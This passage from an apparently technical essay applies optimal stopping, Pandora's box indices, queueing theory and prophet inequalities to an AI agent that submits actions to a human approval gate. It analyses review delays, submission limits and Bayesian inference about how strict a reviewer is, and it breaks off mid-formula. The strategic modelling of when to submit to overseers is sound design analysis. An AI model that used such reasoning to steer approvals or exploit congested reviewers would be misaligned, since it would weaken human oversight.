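$$P(i \text{ runs}) = p_i\,P(i \text{ submitted}).$$

The agent's expected spending on reviews of action $i$ is $c\,P(i \text{ submitted})$, which is therefore $(c/p_i)\,P(i \text{ runs})$. Subtracting this from the expected value of action $i$ and adding up over all the actions gives the agent's expected net value:

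$$\sum_i P(i \text{ runs})\left(x_i - \frac{c}{p_i}\right).$$

This is what the agent would get if reviews had no cost and each action had a value of only $x_i - c/p_i$. The best-first argument applies to these reduced values, so the agent should submit actions in decreasing order of $x - c/p$ and stop when that quantity is no longer positive. The deduction $c/p$ is the average review cost per approval, since an action with a one-in-five chance of approval takes five attempts on average to produce one approval.

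The quantity $x - c/p$ is a special case of an index from Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Weitzman's searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes with unknown rewards, pays to open each one, and finally keeps the best reward she has found. Each box has a reservation price $z$, the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. It solves

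$$c = E\left[(X - z)^+\right].$$

Pandora opens the boxes in decreasing order of $z$ and stops once her best reward so far is above the reservation price of every closed box. A submission is like a box that contains $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The equation becomes $c = p(x - z)$, so $z = x - c/p$. Pandora may keep opening boxes after a success, while at a gate the first approved action runs and the process ends. This makes no difference here, because a success is worth more than its own reservation price, and so more than all the remaining ones, which means Pandora would stop too.

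An agent can submit two actions, A and B, with a review cost of 1 for each. A is worth 10 and has a 20% chance of approval, so its index is 10 − 1/0.2 = 5. B is worth 8 and has an 80% chance, so its index is 8 − 1/0.8 = 6.75, and the agent should submit it first. Submitting B yields 0.8 × 8 − 1 = 5.4 on average. If the reviewer refuses B, which happens 20% of the time, the agent submits A for an expected 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. The expected total is 5.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.6, compared with 1 + 0.8 × 5.4 = 5.32 if the agent submits A first.

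*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, describes a general result that we can use to check the 5.6. The best policy's expected net value equals the expected maximum of the rewards after capping each one at its index. This maximum is 6.75 80% of the time, and it is 5 when the reviewer would refuse the second action and approve the first, which happens 4% of the time. The expected maximum is therefore 5.4 + 0.2 = 5.6.

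The right order depends on how much the reviewer's time is worth. The two indices are equal when $c$ is about 0.53. Below that, the agent should submit the action worth 10 first. If $c$ is 2 or more, that action isn't worth submitting at all.

Even when reviews take a lot of time or money, it can be right to start with an option that will probably fail. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha has the higher average return and the lower risk, but the firm should develop omega first. After discounting, that order is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The firm can skip alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop it if omega fails.

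The index rule is less robust than best-first submission with free reviews because it needs the acceptance probabilities and its derivation assumes that acceptances are independent. If one refusal makes others more likely, the agent has to update its probabilities as it goes. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) studies a version of the rule that recalculates the indices after each box. The time a review takes may also depend on earlier reviews, since a reviewer who has just read one patch can read a variant of it quickly. *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost* (2023) shows that some optimal strategy still follows a fixed list and stops at the first success when each box contains either a known prize or nothing.

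Once reviews have a cost, the prophet is no longer a useful benchmark. Correa, Gergatsouli and Ziliotto (2025) show in *The Role of Commitment in Optimal Stopping* that no policy can guarantee any positive fraction of the prophet's net value, even if nothing expires. Their example, adapted to a gate, has 10,000 actions, each worth 10,000 if approved and each with a one-in-a-million chance of approval, and a review cost of 1. A submission brings 0.01 on average, so the agent should submit nothing and gets zero. The prophet knows which actions would be approved, submits one if there are any, and averages about 99 after the review cost. A fairer benchmark is the best policy that has the same information as the agent, which is the index rule.

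### A limit on the number of submissions

Some gates, such as Claude Code's auto mode, limit the number of attempts instead of penalizing each one. A limit can also protect against false approvals, since each further attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make one.

Raghavan, Purohit and Gollapudi (2019), in *Hiring Under Uncertainty*, solve this problem for an employer with one vacancy and time for at most $t$ offers. The employer knows how valuable each candidate is and how likely each is to accept. Whichever $t$ candidates it picks, it should approach them in decreasing order of value, because the order matters only if two of them would both accept, and then the better one should come first. The remaining problem is which candidates to leave out. Number them from most to least valuable, and let $S(i,s)$ be the best expected value from candidates $i$ onwards with $s$ offers left.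 Then

$$S(i,s) = \max\left\{p_i x_i + (1-p_i)\,S(i+1,s-1),\; S(i+1,s)\right\}.$$

The first term is for making the offer and the second for skipping the candidate. A computer can fill in the table in about $n \times t$ steps.

Shortcuts don't always find the best choice. For example, the agent might have two actions in addition to the earlier pair, one worth 12 with a 5% chance of approval and one worth 3 with a 90% chance. Reviews are free again, but the agent may make only two submissions.

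| How the agent picks two actions | Values, in order of submission | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 12, then 10 | 2.50 |
| Highest acceptance probability | 3, then 8 | 3.34 |
| Highest value times probability | 8, then 3 | 6.94 |
| The recurrence | 10, then 8 | 7.12 |

The best plan submits the 10 first, even though it has only a 20% chance of approval, because the 8 is a good fallback. With a single attempt, the agent should submit the 8, which yields 6.4 on average. Three attempts yield an average of 7.55 and four yield 7.77, so each extra attempt adds less than the one before. A designer can weigh these gains against the reviewer's time and the risk of a false approval.

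When attempts are limited, the agent's choice of what to submit should also depend on its estimates of what the reviewer will approve. Without a limit, submitting candidates from best to worst works even without those estimates. Raghavan and colleagues note that their results require only the average value of each candidate, but are sensitive to errors in the acceptance probabilities.

The problem is harder if the agent needs several approvals, such as two bug fixes out of four proposals, because the best order no longer always runs from most to least valuable. In an example from Raghavan and colleagues, an employer has two places to fill and time for three offers. One candidate is worth 1 and certain to accept, two are worth 1 and accept half the time, and the last is worth 2 and accepts one time in ten. Starting with the certain candidate gives an average total of at most 1.75. Starting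 with one of the two who accept half the time raises the average to 1.8, because if that candidate accepts, the employer can try the one worth 2 and still hire the certain candidate if the offer is refused.

Raghavan and colleagues give an efficient method that guarantees half of the optimum for any number of places. Epstein and Ma (2022), in *Selection and Ordering Policies for Hiring Pipelines via Linear Programming*, raise this guarantee to at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the number of places grows. They also simulated making offers in parallel, with one outstanding offer per open place. This gained little over making single offers in sequence unless time was extremely short, though they caution that the result depends on how they generated the candidates.

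### Options that partly expire

A patch that has fallen out of date is neither fully available nor gone. Benomar, Baudry and Perchet (2024), in *Lookback Prophet Inequalities*, study a chooser who can return to an option it passed over and recover a fraction $\gamma$ of its value. When the options come up in a fixed order, the best possible guarantee against the prophet is

$$\frac{1}{2-\gamma}.$$

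This is one half if nothing is recoverable, two thirds if half the value is, and 0.91 if 90% is.

A version of the earlier worst case shows why no rule can do better. A sure option worth 1 is followed by a long shot with a small probability $\varepsilon$, but the long shot is now worth $(1-\gamma)/\varepsilon$. Taking the sure option yields 1. Waiting yields an average of $1-\gamma$ from the long shot, plus nearly $\gamma$ from going back to the sure option when the long shot fails, which is also about 1 in total. The prophet gets about $(1-\gamma) + 1 = 2 - \gamma$.

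A single threshold achieves the guarantee, which also holds for a gate with immediate verdicts. The agent submits each action above the threshold as it comes up. If the reviewer refuses them all, the agent submits the actions it passed over, starting with the best. It then gets a fraction $\gamma$ of what the prophet gets, the same as a chooser without a reviewer would get in that position.

Some kinds of recall don't improve the guarantee. If going back to an option reduces its value by a fixed amount, for example because an old patch needs updating, the guarantee stays at one half, because every option might be worth less than that amount. It also stays at one half if an option loses, say, 10% of its value at each step, because a long run of worthless options might separate two good ones. Both kinds of recall can still help in ordinary cases.

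Other options keep their full value until a known deadline. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Weitzman's order can then perform badly. In one version of its example, an agent can inspect two options, one per round. The first costs 0.99 to inspect, is available only in the first round, and has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1. The second costs 0.9899 to inspect, can wait until the second round, and has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Their indices are 1 and 1.01, so Weitzman's rule starts with the second option, and the first expires before the agent can inspect it. This nets about 0.01 on average, while inspecting the first option and taking its value nets 1.

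Qin and colleagues prove that a simple plan gets at least half of the best achievable net value. The agent chooses in advance which options to inspect and in what order, respecting the deadlines, and takes the first one that clears a fixed threshold. At a gate with known values, this means choosing a cutoff $t$ and finding the set of actions that the agent can submit in time, one per round, with the largest total of

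$$p_i\left(x_i - \frac{c}{p_i} - t\right)^+.$$

The agent adjusts $t$ until this total equals $t$, then submits the contributing actions in order of their deadlines. The best earlier guarantee for this problem was about a quarter.

### Choosing which option to look at first

Sometimes an agent can choose the order in which it looks at options but loses each one when it moves on to the next. For example, it might be able to ask suppliers for quotes in any order, but each quote lapses when it asks the next supplier.

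In the server example, the agent expected 4.75 when the safe offer worth 4 came first, followed by the one worth 10 or 2 and then the one worth 6. If it could leave the safe offer until last, it would expect 6.25, the same as the prophet, even though every offer still expires. Submitting the 6 would then bring an expected 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, since the safe offer would remain after a rejection. Before that, the agent would submit the uncertain offer if it was worth 10, expecting 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and otherwise pass and expect 5, for an average of 6.25.

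Choosing the order doesn't always let the agent match the prophet. If all the options have the same distribution, the order makes no difference, and no rule can guarantee more than about 0.74544 of the prophet's expected value. In *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D*, Peng and Tang (2026) prove a guarantee of 0.74500001, up from the previous best of 0.7258. When the options come up in random order, the best known guarantee is 0.688, and no rule can guarantee more than 0.7235.

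Peng and Tang's algorithm gives each option a random inspection time, drawn from a distribution designed for that option, and a threshold that depends on the time. The agent inspects the options in order of these times and takes the first that clears its threshold. The distributions and thresholds are designed so that, whatever an option turns out to be worth, the agent takes it with probability 0.745 times the chance that it is the best. The agent's expected value is therefore 0.745 times the prophet's. The same guarantee holds at a gate with immediate and independent verdicts, by the reduction lemma of Martinez and colleagues.

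### Showing the human several actions at once

If options stay available, the agent could also show the reviewer a list and let them choose. When the reviewer and the agent rank the actions the same way, this leads to the same action as best-first submission but gives the reviewer more to read. With three actions and an 80% chance of approval for each, the reviewer reads 1.24 submissions on average if the agent sends them one at a time, and three if it sends them together.

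A list is more useful when the human knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent rates two patches at 8 and 7, but the reviewer knows that the second also fixes another bug and is worth 9. A reviewer who sees only the first patch may well approve it because nothing is wrong with it. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) similarly argues for offering several recommendations, which let users better match the outcome to their preferences. It also models how users trade off the effort of explaining what they want against relying on the set they receive.

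Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested lists of this kind in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. Their 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds in total of a game about fighting a wildfire in a forest of 100 tiles, laid out in a grid. At each step, the player picked one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring tiles. Players lost one point for each tile that caught fire.

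An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning tile, with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The system added a small random boost to the score of every tile except the best, then offered the player only the tiles within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best score. With $\varepsilon = 1$, players could choose any burning tile. With $\varepsilon$ close to 0, they had almost no choice but to follow the AI. The researchers varied $\varepsilon$ across games and developed a search method to find the best setting with fewer trials. The method tests the midpoints of ranges of $\varepsilon$, discards the ranges that do poorly, and splits the rest in half.

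The best margin was about 0.1. At that setting, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than that of the AI alone. The reward counts lost tiles, so the first figure means that roughly 30% fewer tiles caught fire. The AI alone was far better than unaided players, so most of the gain came from removing bad choices. Players with the shortened list did slightly better than the AI, so their own choices also helped.

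These results come from a single toy game, as Straitouri and colleagues point out. The experiment didn't test an approval gate, where the AI would propose one tile at a time and the player would accept or refuse it, so the results don't show whether a list works better than a sequence. Players also had to pick something from the list, whereas a list used as a safety gate would need an option to refuse everything on it.

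## Allowing for the time a verdict takes

So far the reviewer has answered every submission immediately, but people take longer. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (Choi and Joshi, 2026) notes that human approvals can last minutes or hours, and uses 30 minutes as a reference wait.

If every option stays available, waiting for a verdict delays the outcome without making it worse. Suppose an agent has three options with uniformly distributed values and submits them best first to a reviewer who approves 80% of submissions. It would need 1.24 reviews per decision on average. If each review took half an hour, a decision would take about 37 minutes, and the agent would still match the prophet. If options expire, the agent also loses any that arrive while it waits.

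### A submission that blocks the agent

The full model of Martinez and colleagues attaches a random delay $D_i$ to each submission. While the reviewer considers action $i$, the agent can't submit anything else, and the next $D_i$ candidates pass by. If the reviewer approves, the agent collects the action's full value. If not, the agent resumes at candidate $i + D_i + 1$. The delays are independent and have the same distribution, with mean $d$.

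The delay is the number of candidates lost during review. A half-hour review has a delay of zero if no candidate expires in that time, and a delay of ten if a new price quote replaces the old one every three minutes.

Let $R_i = E[V_{i+D_i+1}]$ be what the agent can expect after a refusal of action $i$. The recursion becomes

$$V_i = E\left[\max\left(V_{i+1},\; p_i X_i + (1-p_i)R_i\right)\right].$$

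Martinez and colleagues prove that, for any delay distribution with mean $d$, the agent gets at least $1/(d+2)$ of the prophet's expected value, and that no rule can guarantee more.

| Average delay $d$ | Candidates used up by a refused submission, on average | Guaranteed share of the prophet's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.08 |

The value-aware chooser has the same floor against the prophet. The agent gets at least half of what the value-aware chooser gets, however long the delay, because both have to wait for verdicts. To prove this, Martinez and colleagues split each action's value into a base amount, equal to the agent's threshold for that action, and the excess above it. The value-aware chooser can get at most the best result possible from the base amounts alone, plus the total expected excess. In the worst case, the excesses are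 rare, large prizes, and the agent can secure the larger of these two quantities.

### Why the floor is 1/(d+2)

The proof compares the prophet's gains with the value the agent loses by waiting. Since the agent can always pass, $V_i$ never rises as fewer candidates remain, so $V_1 \ge V_{i+1} \ge R_i$.

1. At step $i$, the agent could submit only if $X_i$ is above $V_1$, and otherwise pass. Passing is worth $V_{i+1}$, which is at least $R_i$. Submitting is worth $R_i + p_i(X_i - R_i)$, which is at least $R_i + p_i(X_i - V_1)$. The best policy does at least as well as this one, so $p_i\,E[(X_i - V_1)^+] \le V_i - R_i$.
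2. The difference $V_i - R_i$ is the total fall in the agent's prospects over the $D_i + 1$ steps that a refused submission uses up. Add these differences over all $i$. The fall at any one step counts once for each submission whose waiting period would cover that step, and on average at most $d+1$ of them do. All the falls together add up to $V_1$, so the differences add up to at most $(d+1)V_1$.
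3. The prophet's action is worth at most $V_1$ plus the sum of all the acceptable excesses, $A_i(X_i - V_1)^+$. On average, the excesses come to at most $(d+1)V_1$, by the first two steps. The prophet therefore expects at most $(d+2)V_1$, and $V_1$ is what the agent expects.

To see that the bound is tight, suppose that every verdict takes four steps. The first action is worth 20 and the reviewer is sure to approve it. The next 100 are long shots, each worth 10,000 with a one-in-10,000 chance of approval. Each long shot is worth 1 on average, but the agent misses the next four while it waits for a verdict, so it can try only 20 of them. Its expected value is therefore about 20 whether it takes the sure action or skips it to try the long shots. The prophet, who never waits for a verdict, can use any of the 100 and falls back on the sure action if the reviewer would refuse them all. Its expected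 value is 119, so the ratio of the agent's to the prophet's is just above one sixth. Since all the values are fixed, the value-aware chooser does no better than the agent.

If some kinds of action take longer to review than others, a version of the guarantee still holds, but it depends on the slowest reviews. If the delays are fixed, $d$ is the longest of them. If all the actions have the same distribution of values, the floor may be somewhat higher, but Martinez and colleagues report that it can't exceed $1/(d+1)$. They leave open whether a single threshold is still enough to reach the floor when verdicts take time.

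### The threshold now depends on the acceptance probability

With immediate verdicts, the agent should submit any action worth more than the candidates still to come, however likely a refusal is. With a delay, submitting is better than passing when $p_i X_i + (1-p_i)R_i \ge V_{i+1}$, so the threshold is

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\left[V_{i+1} - (1-p_i)R_i\right] = V_{i+1} + \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\left(V_{i+1} - R_i\right).$$

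The second form is the old threshold plus an extra term. The last bracket is the value the agent loses if the reviewer refuses, and $(1-p_i)/p_i$ is the average number of refusals per approval when the acceptance probability is $p_i$. With no delay, $R_i$ equals $V_{i+1}$ and the extra term is zero.

Suppose the remaining candidates are worth 10 if the agent passes now, but only 6 by the time a refusal arrives.

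| Acceptance probability | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 46 |

The agent should submit an action worth 12 that the reviewer will probably approve, but skip one worth 40 that has a 10% chance of approval. The student looking for a flat now has a reason to skip an attractive one she is unlikely to get, because other flats will be taken while she waits for an answer.

In the example of three uniform values with an 80% chance of approval, let each verdict take one step. The last action is still worth 0.4 on average. If the reviewer refuses the second action, the third has already gone, so submitting the second is worth $0.8x$ and the threshold is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. That gives $V_2 = 0.5$. A refusal of the first action leaves only the third, so submitting the first is worth $0.8x + 0.2 \times 0.4$ and the threshold is 0.525. The agent's expected value is then

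$$V_1 = 0.525 \times 0.5 + \int_{0.525}^{1}(0.8x + 0.08)\,dx = 0.590,$$

compared with 0.627 when verdicts are immediate. The ratio to the prophet's 0.688 is 0.86, far above the floor of one third. The delay itself causes nearly all of the loss. An agent that ignored it and kept the old thresholds would still average 0.588.

A delay also makes it useful for the agent to predict the reviewer's verdict on the current action, which did not help when verdicts were immediate. An agent with perfect predictions would never submit an action the reviewer would refuse, so it would never lose candidates by waiting. Its expected value would return to 0.627, the same as with immediate verdicts.

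### When there is no second submission

If the delay is at least $n-1$ steps, or if a refusal ends the agent's turn, the agent gets only one attempt. Then $R_i = 0$, and the agent should submit when $p_i X_i \ge V_{i+1}$. This rule multiplies the action's value by its chance of approval and compares the result with the value of waiting, which is correct here but would be a mistake if verdicts were immediate.

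With two or more steps of delay in the uniform example, the agent's thresholds are the same as they would be without a gate, but its expected value is 0.556 instead of 0.695. This 20% loss equals the reviewer's refusal rate. When verdicts are immediate, the loss is about 10%.

Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (1998), in *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities*, analysed a more general version of this problem. In their example, a firm hires a typist using a short test, which is a noisy sign of how well the typist will do the job. At a gate, the agent can see the action's value but not the verdict. They prove that the chooser still gets at least half as much as a prophet who sees all the test results but not the true abilities. The proof replaces each hidden payoff with its average given the visible sign, which here is $p_i X_i$, and applies the classical prophet inequality to those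 averages. A single threshold on $p_i X_i$ therefore guarantees half of the value-aware chooser's expected value.

Against a prophet who also knows the hidden part, the guarantee falls to $1/n$. The agent can choose the action with the highest $p_i E[X_i]$ in advance and submit only that. The prophet expects at most the sum of these values over all $n$ actions, which is at most $n$ times the largest. Ten actions worth 1, each with a 1% chance of approval, come close to this limit. The agent expects 0.01 and the prophet 0.096, so the ratio is 0.105. Adding more such actions lowers the ratio, because the prophet benefits from every extra chance of approval and the agent can use only one.

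### Faster review

The theorem applies most directly to shortening the delay. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found a median wait of one to five minutes for a first review, but it had no matched human baseline. If the quote changes every three minutes, replacing a 30-minute human review with a three-minute automated one would cut $d$ from 10 to 1 and raise the floor from 0.08 to 0.33. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the automated reviewer misses.

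For human reviewers, the wait often consists mostly of other people's requests. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to human review of AI output. If requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them, the average wait before the review starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot m.$$

Here $m$ is the average time a review takes, $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer spends reviewing, and $c$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. Suppose reviews average five minutes, $c = 1$, and an option expires every ten minutes.

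| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a verdict | Approximate $d$ | Floor, $1/(d+2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 1 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 50 minutes | 5 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 100 minutes | 10 | 0.08 |

The floors are approximate because the theorem requires independent delays, but an agent that meets a long queue on one attempt will probably meet one on the next.

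Requests wait longer when review times are uneven. Suppose a reviewer is busy 80% of the time. If every review takes exactly five minutes, the average wait is 10 minutes. If nine in ten reviews take one minute and the tenth takes 41, the average review still takes five minutes, but the average wait is 68 minutes. Sending difficult requests to a separate reviewer can therefore shorten the wait for the rest considerably.

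Sharing a queue between reviewers also shortens the wait. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, gives the formula for several reviewers. With two reviewers, each busy 80% of the time, the average wait is about 9 minutes with a shared queue and 20 minutes with separate queues. The framework treats a referral to a human as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone.

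A shorter wait doesn't always mean a better review process. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the rational response to a congested queue is to check fewer AI outputs and spend less time on each one checked, because every minute of checking delays everything behind it.

### Fewer requests to review

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeping human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar. This can greatly shorten the queue because the average wait is proportional to $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. If a reviewer who averages five minutes per request is busy 90% of the time, and a fifth of the requests no longer need review, the average wait falls from 45 minutes to 13.

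The theorem captures only this indirect gain. Exempting some actions doesn't raise the floor if reviewing the others takes as long as before. In the worst case above, giving the sure action standing approval would make no difference, because the loss comes from the long shots that still need human review.

A model can also reduce the load by screening out submissions that the human would refuse. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow in which AI workers produce outputs, an LLM judge may screen them, and a human must approve everything before release. Rejected outputs go back to the workers. In one example, 30% of outputs are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct ones and passes 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it passes 63 correct and 6 wrong. Screening lowers the number of human reviews per completed task from 1.43 to 1.10, but raises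 the number of attempts by the AI workers from 1.43 to 1.59 because the judge sends some correct work back.

How much the judges should screen depends on which resource is scarce. In this example, with five AI workers and three judges, the judges should screen everything if there are six or fewer human reviewers, and nothing if there are ten or more. Between about seven and ten, the system should screen less even though the judges have time to spare, because unnecessary rework takes up the workers' time.

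Lin and Zhang also simulated policies that start a waiting task whenever a worker is free. One used the optimal amount of screening and completed as many tasks as the best policy, but its queue for human review kept growing. A designer who tracked only completed tasks would miss the growing queue, and an agent with expiring options would lose more of them with each submission. The stable policy also limits how many tasks the workers have in progress. The model assumes human reviewers never make mistakes and maximises the number of completed tasks rather than the value of the chosen action, so it is more useful for predicting delays than for judging safety.

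*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains that limiting reviewers' hours protects them from overload but lets the backlog grow, which lengthens the wait. The average wait is the backlog divided by the rate of review, so 60 requests reviewed at 12 an hour mean a five-hour wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the age of the approval queue and, when requests exceed the reviewers' capacity, slowing down submissions, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

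### Working while a verdict is pending

The agent can keep working while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate that saves the proposed action, gives the agent a reference number and lets it continue with other tasks until the verdict arrives. The agent can then use the waiting time, but the theorem's floor doesn't change if it still can't submit other candidates for the same decision.

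Having other work to do can change when an agent should ask a human. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that lack information and can either search for it or ask a human they share with other agents. An agent may do better to search first if it has nothing else to do, but to ask at once if it has other work to do while it waits. In their numerical example, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. The agents are asking for information rather than approval, but an approval gate has the same trade-off between the agent's time and the reviewer's.

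The theorem assumes the agent can have only one submission pending, so it doesn't apply if the agent can submit other candidates for the same decision while it waits. If the delay is fixed, the agent can treat every pending submission as already refused and continue with the rule for immediate verdicts. When an approval arrives, that action runs and the agent withdraws any later submissions. The result is the same as with immediate verdicts, so the floor returns to one half and the expected value in the uniform example to 0.627.

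However, the reviewer may have more to read. With a one-step delay, this agent makes 1.69 submissions per decision, compared with 1.10 for one that has to wait. If all the requests came from such agents, a reviewer who was 60% busy would become 93% busy. The longer queue would leave more submissions pending at once. With a delay of two steps or more, the agents would make 2.06 submissions per decision, which is more than the reviewer could handle. If the reviewer reads each agent's submissions in order, and the gate removes the remaining ones as soon as one is approved, the reviewer reads only 1.17 submissions per decision.

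## When one verdict predicts the next

The guarantees for expiring options assume that the agent learns nothing about one verdict from another. But the same person usually judges every submission, and some people are stricter than others. Several actions may also fall under one policy. If the company has banned new suppliers, a reviewer who refuses one for that reason will refuse the next too. Or the reviewer may have misunderstood the task. A reviewer who mistakes a test database for the live one, for example, will refuse every action that touches it until somebody explains.

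An average approval rate doesn't show whether one verdict predicts the next. The 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's manual prompts would be the same whether every user approved a random 93% of them, or 93% of equally active users approved everything and the rest refused everything. A designer can learn more by comparing the overall refusal rate with the rate just after a refusal. If the second is much higher, the verdicts are probably correlated.

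Martinez and colleagues show that correlation between the verdicts on different actions can reduce the guarantee to almost nothing. They expect their results to stay the same, however, when a verdict depends on the action's own value.

### An example where the guarantee disappears

Their example adapts a construction by Hill and Kertz. There are $n$ actions, and action $i$ is worth $p^{-(i-1)}$. If $p = 0.5$, for example, the first four values are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The reviewer would approve every action up to some random point and none after it. The first action is always acceptable, and each later one is acceptable with probability $p$ if the one before it was, so action $i$ is acceptable with probability $p^{i-1}$. The reviewer gives each verdict immediately, and the agent knows all of this except where the approvals stop.

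If the agent passes over the first $i-1$ actions and submits action $i$, it collects $p^{-(i-1)}$ with probability $p^{i-1}$, which is 1 on average. If the reviewer refuses, the approvals have already stopped, so every later submission will fail too. Every strategy that submits anything therefore earns exactly 1 on average.

The prophet knows where the approvals stop and takes the last acceptable action. For each $j$ below $n$, the approvals stop just after action $j$ with probability $p^{j-1}(1-p)$, and the prophet then gets $p^{-(j-1)}$. Each of these cases adds $1-p$ to its average. The case where the approvals never stop adds 1, so the prophet expects

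$$1 + (n-1)(1-p).$$

| Number of actions, with $p = 0.5$ | Agent | Prophet | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 0.02 |

We can see how much of this comes from the correlation by making the verdicts independent while keeping the same ten actions and their individual acceptance probabilities. The agent should then skip the first three actions and submit the rest in turn, which gives an expected value of 5.82. The prophet's expected value is 8.41, so the ratio is 0.69.

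As $p$ approaches zero, the ratio in the correlated example approaches $1/n$. No example can have a lower ratio, because the agent can still commit in advance to the single most promising action, which guarantees $1/n$ as it did when only one submission was possible. In *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming*, Bayrak, Pınar and Vohra (2026) derive the same $1/n$ lower bound for dependent rewards in a more general setting where the chooser can divide its resources among several requests.

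A perfect forecast of the current verdict wouldn't help the agent here. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) uses a version without a reviewer, in which the chooser sees each value before deciding. The value starts at 1. At each step it is multiplied by a large number $B$ with probability $1/B$, and otherwise falls to zero for good. The next value equals the current one on average, so no rule for when to stop can average more than 1.

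### What does the damage

Strong correlation between verdicts does not by itself remove the agent's guarantee of half the prophet's expected value. Suppose a reviewer will either approve everything or refuse everything, so the verdicts are perfectly correlated. The agent can act as if the reviewer will approve, because its choices don't matter otherwise. The chance of refusal reduces the agent's expected value and the prophet's in the same proportion, so the guarantee still holds.

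In the example above, the reviewer's limit is somewhere in the middle of the sequence, and the most valuable actions are the most likely to be beyond it. This part is quite plausible. A reviewer may tolerate only so much risk, and an agent's options may come up in order of ambition, from restarting a service to changing its configuration to migrating its database. The reviewer approves everything up to her limit, which the agent doesn't know.

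The growth in value is much less plausible. With ten actions, the last is worth 512 times as much as the first, and with 100, about $6 \times 10^{29}$ times as much. If the last action is worth $R$ times the first, the prophet in this family of examples expects at most $1 + \ln R$. For $R = 10$ that is 3.3, so the ratio can't fall below 0.30. A designer is therefore unlikely to meet a gate with a ratio of 0.02, but might meet one with a ratio well below one half.

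The damage also depends on the small actions coming up first and expiring. If the actions stayed available, the agent could submit them from best to worst and match the prophet. It would also match the prophet if the actions expired but came up from largest to smallest.

The reviewer could also fix the problem by stating her limit in advance. With ten actions, this would raise the agent's average from 1 to 5.5 without her approving anything she would otherwise have refused.

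### Strict or lenient?

In less extreme cases, the agent can use each refusal to revise its estimate of what the reviewer will approve. Suppose the agent receives four offers of computing capacity, each of which expires when the next arrives. The first, second and fourth come from new suppliers and are worth 10 each. The third comes from a supplier with standing approval and is worth 3. The reviewer is equally likely to be lenient, approving new suppliers 80% of the time, or strict, approving them 20% of the time. Given her type, her verdicts are independent.

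A lenient reviewer refuses 20% of new suppliers and a strict one 80%. By Bayes' rule, each refusal multiplies the odds that the reviewer is lenient by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. If the odds start at 1:1, they fall to 1:4 after one refusal and 1:16 after two.

| Refusals so far | Chance that the reviewer is lenient | Chance that she approves the next new supplier | Average value of waiting for the fourth offer |
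|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 2.35 |

The agent should submit the first offer and, if the reviewer refuses it, the second. If she refuses both, the agent should take the safe offer worth 3, because waiting for the fourth is now worth only 2.35. After only one refusal, waiting would still have been right. An agent that treated the verdicts as independent would still value the fourth offer at 5 and would pass over the safe one.

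The better policy averages 7.62 and the naive one 7.40. The better policy therefore achieves 0.93 of the prophet's average of 8.18. Telling the agent at the start which type of reviewer it has would raise its average only to 7.72, because it learns much of what it needs from the refusals. The same plan (two ambitious submissions, then the safe one) is best if all four offers stay available but the agent can make only three submissions.

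The agent should also be choosier before the reviewer has refused anything. Suppose only two offers remain, both from new suppliers, and the last is worth 10. With independent verdicts and an even chance of approval, the agent should submit the current offer if it is worth at least 5. With a reviewer of unknown type, submitting an offer worth $x$ brings $0.5x + 0.5 \times 3.2$ on average, where 3.2 is the expected value of the last offer after a refusal, so $x$ has to be at least 6.8. The threshold is higher because an approval ends the search, and most approvals come from lenient reviewers, who would probably have approved the better offer too.

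In general, let $q$ be the current chance of approval, $V$ the value of the remaining candidates if the agent passes, and $V^-$ their value after a refusal. The agent should submit when

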